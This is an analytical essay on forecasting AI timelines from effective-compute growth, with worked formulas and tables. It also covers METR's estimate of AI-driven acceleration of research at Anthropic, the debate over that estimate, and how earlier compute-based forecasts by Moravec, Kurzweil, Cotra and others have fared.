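A time horizon is a shaky basis for a requirement because nobody knows which horizon is long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). It extrapolates the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the excess doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months.

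METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a similar date to the December 2025 simulation. It uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, which the METR author considers far too sensitive to time horizons.

### What a compute error costs in years

If effective compute grows g-fold per year, the time until it reaches a requirement R is:

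t = ln(R/C) / ln g

C is today's effective compute, measured against the same methods as R. Suppose an ability requires 10^32 FLOP with 2026 methods. Starting from Nesov's 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, developers would reach that level in 4.5 years if effective compute grew twelvefold a year (fourfold from compute and threefold from methods), and in 8.1 years if it grew fourfold a year.

An error by a factor of k in R or C shifts the date by ln k / ln g years:

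| Size of error | Example | Shift at g = 12 | Shift at g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Epoch AI's "confident" error band | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 10× | One order of magnitude | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 18× | Full width of the combined range for the 2028 run | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^17× | Distance between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors | 16 years | 28 years |

Uncertainty about how much training compute is needed to reach a given AI capability can shift a forecast by decades, compared with months for uncertainty about a single run's batch size or utilization.

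Errors in the growth rate add up over time. In the example, compute grows fourfold per year. If methods improve 1.6-fold per year instead of threefold, the wait rises from 4.5 to 6.1 years, and if they improve sixfold, it falls to 3.5. If the requirement were twice as many orders of magnitude away, all three waits would double, and so would the gaps between them.

An error in compute estimates can cancel out of a timeline forecast if it is the same for every model. If a forecaster overestimates every model's training compute (C) threefold and extrapolates from the same models to estimate the compute needed for the next level of ability (R), then R will also be three times too high. The ratio R/C and the forecast date stay the same. The error does not cancel if the forecaster bases R on estimates of the brain's computation instead, or if the error changes over time, for example because estimates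 for recent secret models are too low.

### When growth stops at a limit

The formula assumes steady growth, but training compute might reach a ceiling L before effective compute reaches the requirement R. After that, effective compute can grow only through better methods. If efficiency grows a-fold per year throughout, the total wait becomes ln(R/L) / ln a.

This table returns to the requirement of 10^32 FLOP. Training compute grows fourfold per year until it reaches the ceiling. The last column assumes that efficiency then grows only 1.9-fold per year, the historical rate for runs of a fixed size:

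| Ceiling on training compute | Wait if methods keep improving 3× per year | Wait if they slow to 1.9× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |
| 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7.8 years | 11.9 years |

The first ceiling is Epoch AI's median for 2030, and the second is the largest efficient dense run on H100s. Lowering the ceiling tenfold delays the result by two to five years, so an error in a binding limit changes the result more than the same error in the size of today's runs. A ceiling above about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, such as the latency limit of 2 × 10^31 FLOP, has no effect in this example because developers would meet the requirement first.

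Growth in effective compute is more likely to slow than to stop suddenly. Nesov projects that training compute will grow 2.2-fold per year after 2028. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute will grow tenfold every 1.2 years.

### Requirements that nobody has measured

Critics of the first method object that nobody knows what an ability requires until a model has it. They add that evolution and childhood are different processes from training a neural network, and that the anchors are so far apart that the choice of weights largely determines the result. Cotra's reply, built into the method, was that giving a wide probability distribution is more honest than guessing without numbers, and that readers can substitute their own weights.

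Extrapolating from tests narrows the range of forecasts but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asks whether automating coding requires a time horizon of one month or 100 years at 80% success. Those horizons differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take about 3.4 years at the recent pace of one doubling every four months.

The time horizon measurements are more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about five months of progress at the recent pace.

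A bigger concern is that test tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the projected and internal horizons grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 20 months behind the tests. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the projections, so the delay could be considerably longer.

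### Compute outside the final pre-training run

Forecasts based on the size of the largest training run leave out improvements from other sources, such as the post-training techniques behind GPT-5. Models can also give better answers by generating more text first, which takes compute every time someone uses them.

Forecasters can respond by defining effective compute in terms of measured ability, so that any improvement counts as an efficiency gain, whatever its source. The forecasting model's calculations still work, but effective compute is then just another measure of ability, and estimates of actual FLOP become less useful.

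Reinforcement learning also makes recent trends harder to extrapolate. Developers quickly increased the compute used for it from a small base, which may explain why test scores have improved faster since 2024. Once it makes up most of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave this as a reason to expect progress to slow again.

### AI's contribution to AI research

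The most important new evidence concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than the size of training runs. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to about 15 employees and to internal data on performance, training compute and staffing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

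Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall pace:

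1. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Better methods come from both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research effort is the square root of labour times experiment compute, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
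3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the labour gain needed is perhaps tenfold.

The first step depends on how much of past progress came from training compute. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's estimates that methods must improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast as before correspond to compute shares of a third and a half. If compute grew fourfold while efficiency grew threefold, compute's share would be 56%, and methods would have to improve 3.3 times as fast.

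The resulting tenfold gain is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but there are good reasons to doubt both figures.

### How much experiment compute explains

Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues that Cotra's calculation leaves out growth in experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments.

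*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Doubling experiment compute makes software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Because software is only part of overall progress, overall progress becomes 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI. In the paper, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once experiment compute grows in line with researchers' productivity.

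The same formula makes very high estimates of AI's help look implausible. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, the company should be willing to give up 91% of its experiment compute rather than lose AI, since 0.09^0.45 is about 7^−0.55. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast. The survey compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so the full benefit is larger.

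Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records. The objection still matters for forecasting, because the acceleration could continue with a fixed stock of chips if AI's labour is driving it, but will depend on how fast Anthropic can add compute if experiments are.

Another possibility is that Anthropic benefited late from reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025. On this reading, the same technique sped up each company's progress once. That would explain Anthropic's jump, but METR already accepts that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Its 80% refers to why progress is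 still fast now, and the evidence for that is redacted.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier in response to METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. This figure comes from crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive set of simulations.

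They therefore kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff, was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Filtering like this is a standard way to update a model, but it makes the result depend heavily on a small, unusual subset of the original simulations. If the model's structure was wrong, the remaining simulations may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but could not reach a firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations are a useful check because they don't depend on the model's structure, although some rely on employees' self-reports.

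| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
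| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The last three rows come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Erdil, who co-wrote the study of data movement discussed earlier and now works at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a software-only singularity. In that scenario, AI uses a fixed stock of chips and data so much more efficiently that progress keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance of this within three years and considers the evidence too weak to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo replies that developers are close to automating the whole research process, and that today's weaknesses, such as the need for vast amounts of data, will probably disappear soon afterward.

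Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had previously expected this to take most of a decade.

Davidson's current view falls between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, but sees only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of experiment compute blocks progress immediately, but the shortage could still become a bottleneck later. Many better methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case limits on training compute would hold back faster research.

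Tadepalli adds that METR studied progress in AI research, where results are easy to check. Matching experts in other fields may require data that AI companies can't generate on their own computers. This is a serious objection to the 2028 forecast, but a much weaker one to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

An acceleration would also reduce how much time a given error in a compute estimate represents. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold per year, doubling the pace makes it 144-fold, and a tenfold error represents less than six months of progress. Under Erdil's assumptions, the same error represents much more time. If training compute stopped growing and methods improved 1.9-fold per year, it would represent 3.6 years.

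### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters were using compute to predict human-level AI long before Cotra:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 on supercomputers, 2030 on personal computers |
| Hans Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 |
| Shane Legg | 2001 | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | Median of 2050 |
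| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | Median of 2040 |
| Tom Davidson | 2023 | About 2040 |

The method's record so far is one miss, Moravec's first date, and several forecasts that look reasonable but whose dates are still in the future. The AI Futures Project calls this record surprisingly good, which is a fair description of Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts, since their dates looked eccentric at the time and now fall within the range that experts debate.

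The early forecasters may also turn out to be right partly for the wrong reason, because they compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. A single H100 already runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's central estimate for the brain, and training GPT-4 took about 20 times the compute a human brain uses through childhood and youth. Neither was enough for human-level AI, and developers have needed far more training compute and better methods.

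Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with predicting that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. The report's spending forecast was reasonable. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4 at $490 million. The forecast for algorithmic efficiency was much too low. Cotra assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 2.5 years, which gives a fivefold gain between 2020 and 2026, while the usual estimate of threefold per year gives more than 700-fold.

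Keeping Cotra's compute requirement and changing only the growth rates makes the median date much earlier. Under the original assumptions, effective compute grows about 500-million-fold between 2025 and 2050. At twelvefold per year, the same growth takes eight years, which moves the median to 2033 but would require a training run of over 10^31 FLOP. If training compute stops growing at 2 × 10^29 FLOP and methods keep improving threefold per year, the median is about 2038. Most of the error in the original date therefore came from the growth rates, and doesn't show that the brain was a poor basis for estimating the requirement.

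Davidson's model has had similar trouble with its inputs. The AI Futures Project says that with newer data on compute and methods, the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. The model's compute requirement may also be too high. Multiplying Nesov's figure for 2026 by threefold yearly gains since the early 2020s gives 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP. That is two to three orders of magnitude below the level at which the model predicted AI would do 20% of tasks, yet AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic considerably.

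*AI 2027* at first erred in the opposite direction. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75% after getting more data. By November 2026, however, METR's estimate implied an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. AI appeared to be contributing more to research than the forecasters had expected, even though progress on ordinary benchmarks was slower.

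The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved back and forth. Its April 2025 model put superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028, and its December 2025 version put it around the end of 2031. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the whole group expected a superhuman researcher in 2027. A tenfold error in training compute would have moved these dates by about a year. Most of the movement came from changing estimates of how much AI helps with research. Outsiders can't yet measure that help even as well as they can measure the compute of a secret training run.
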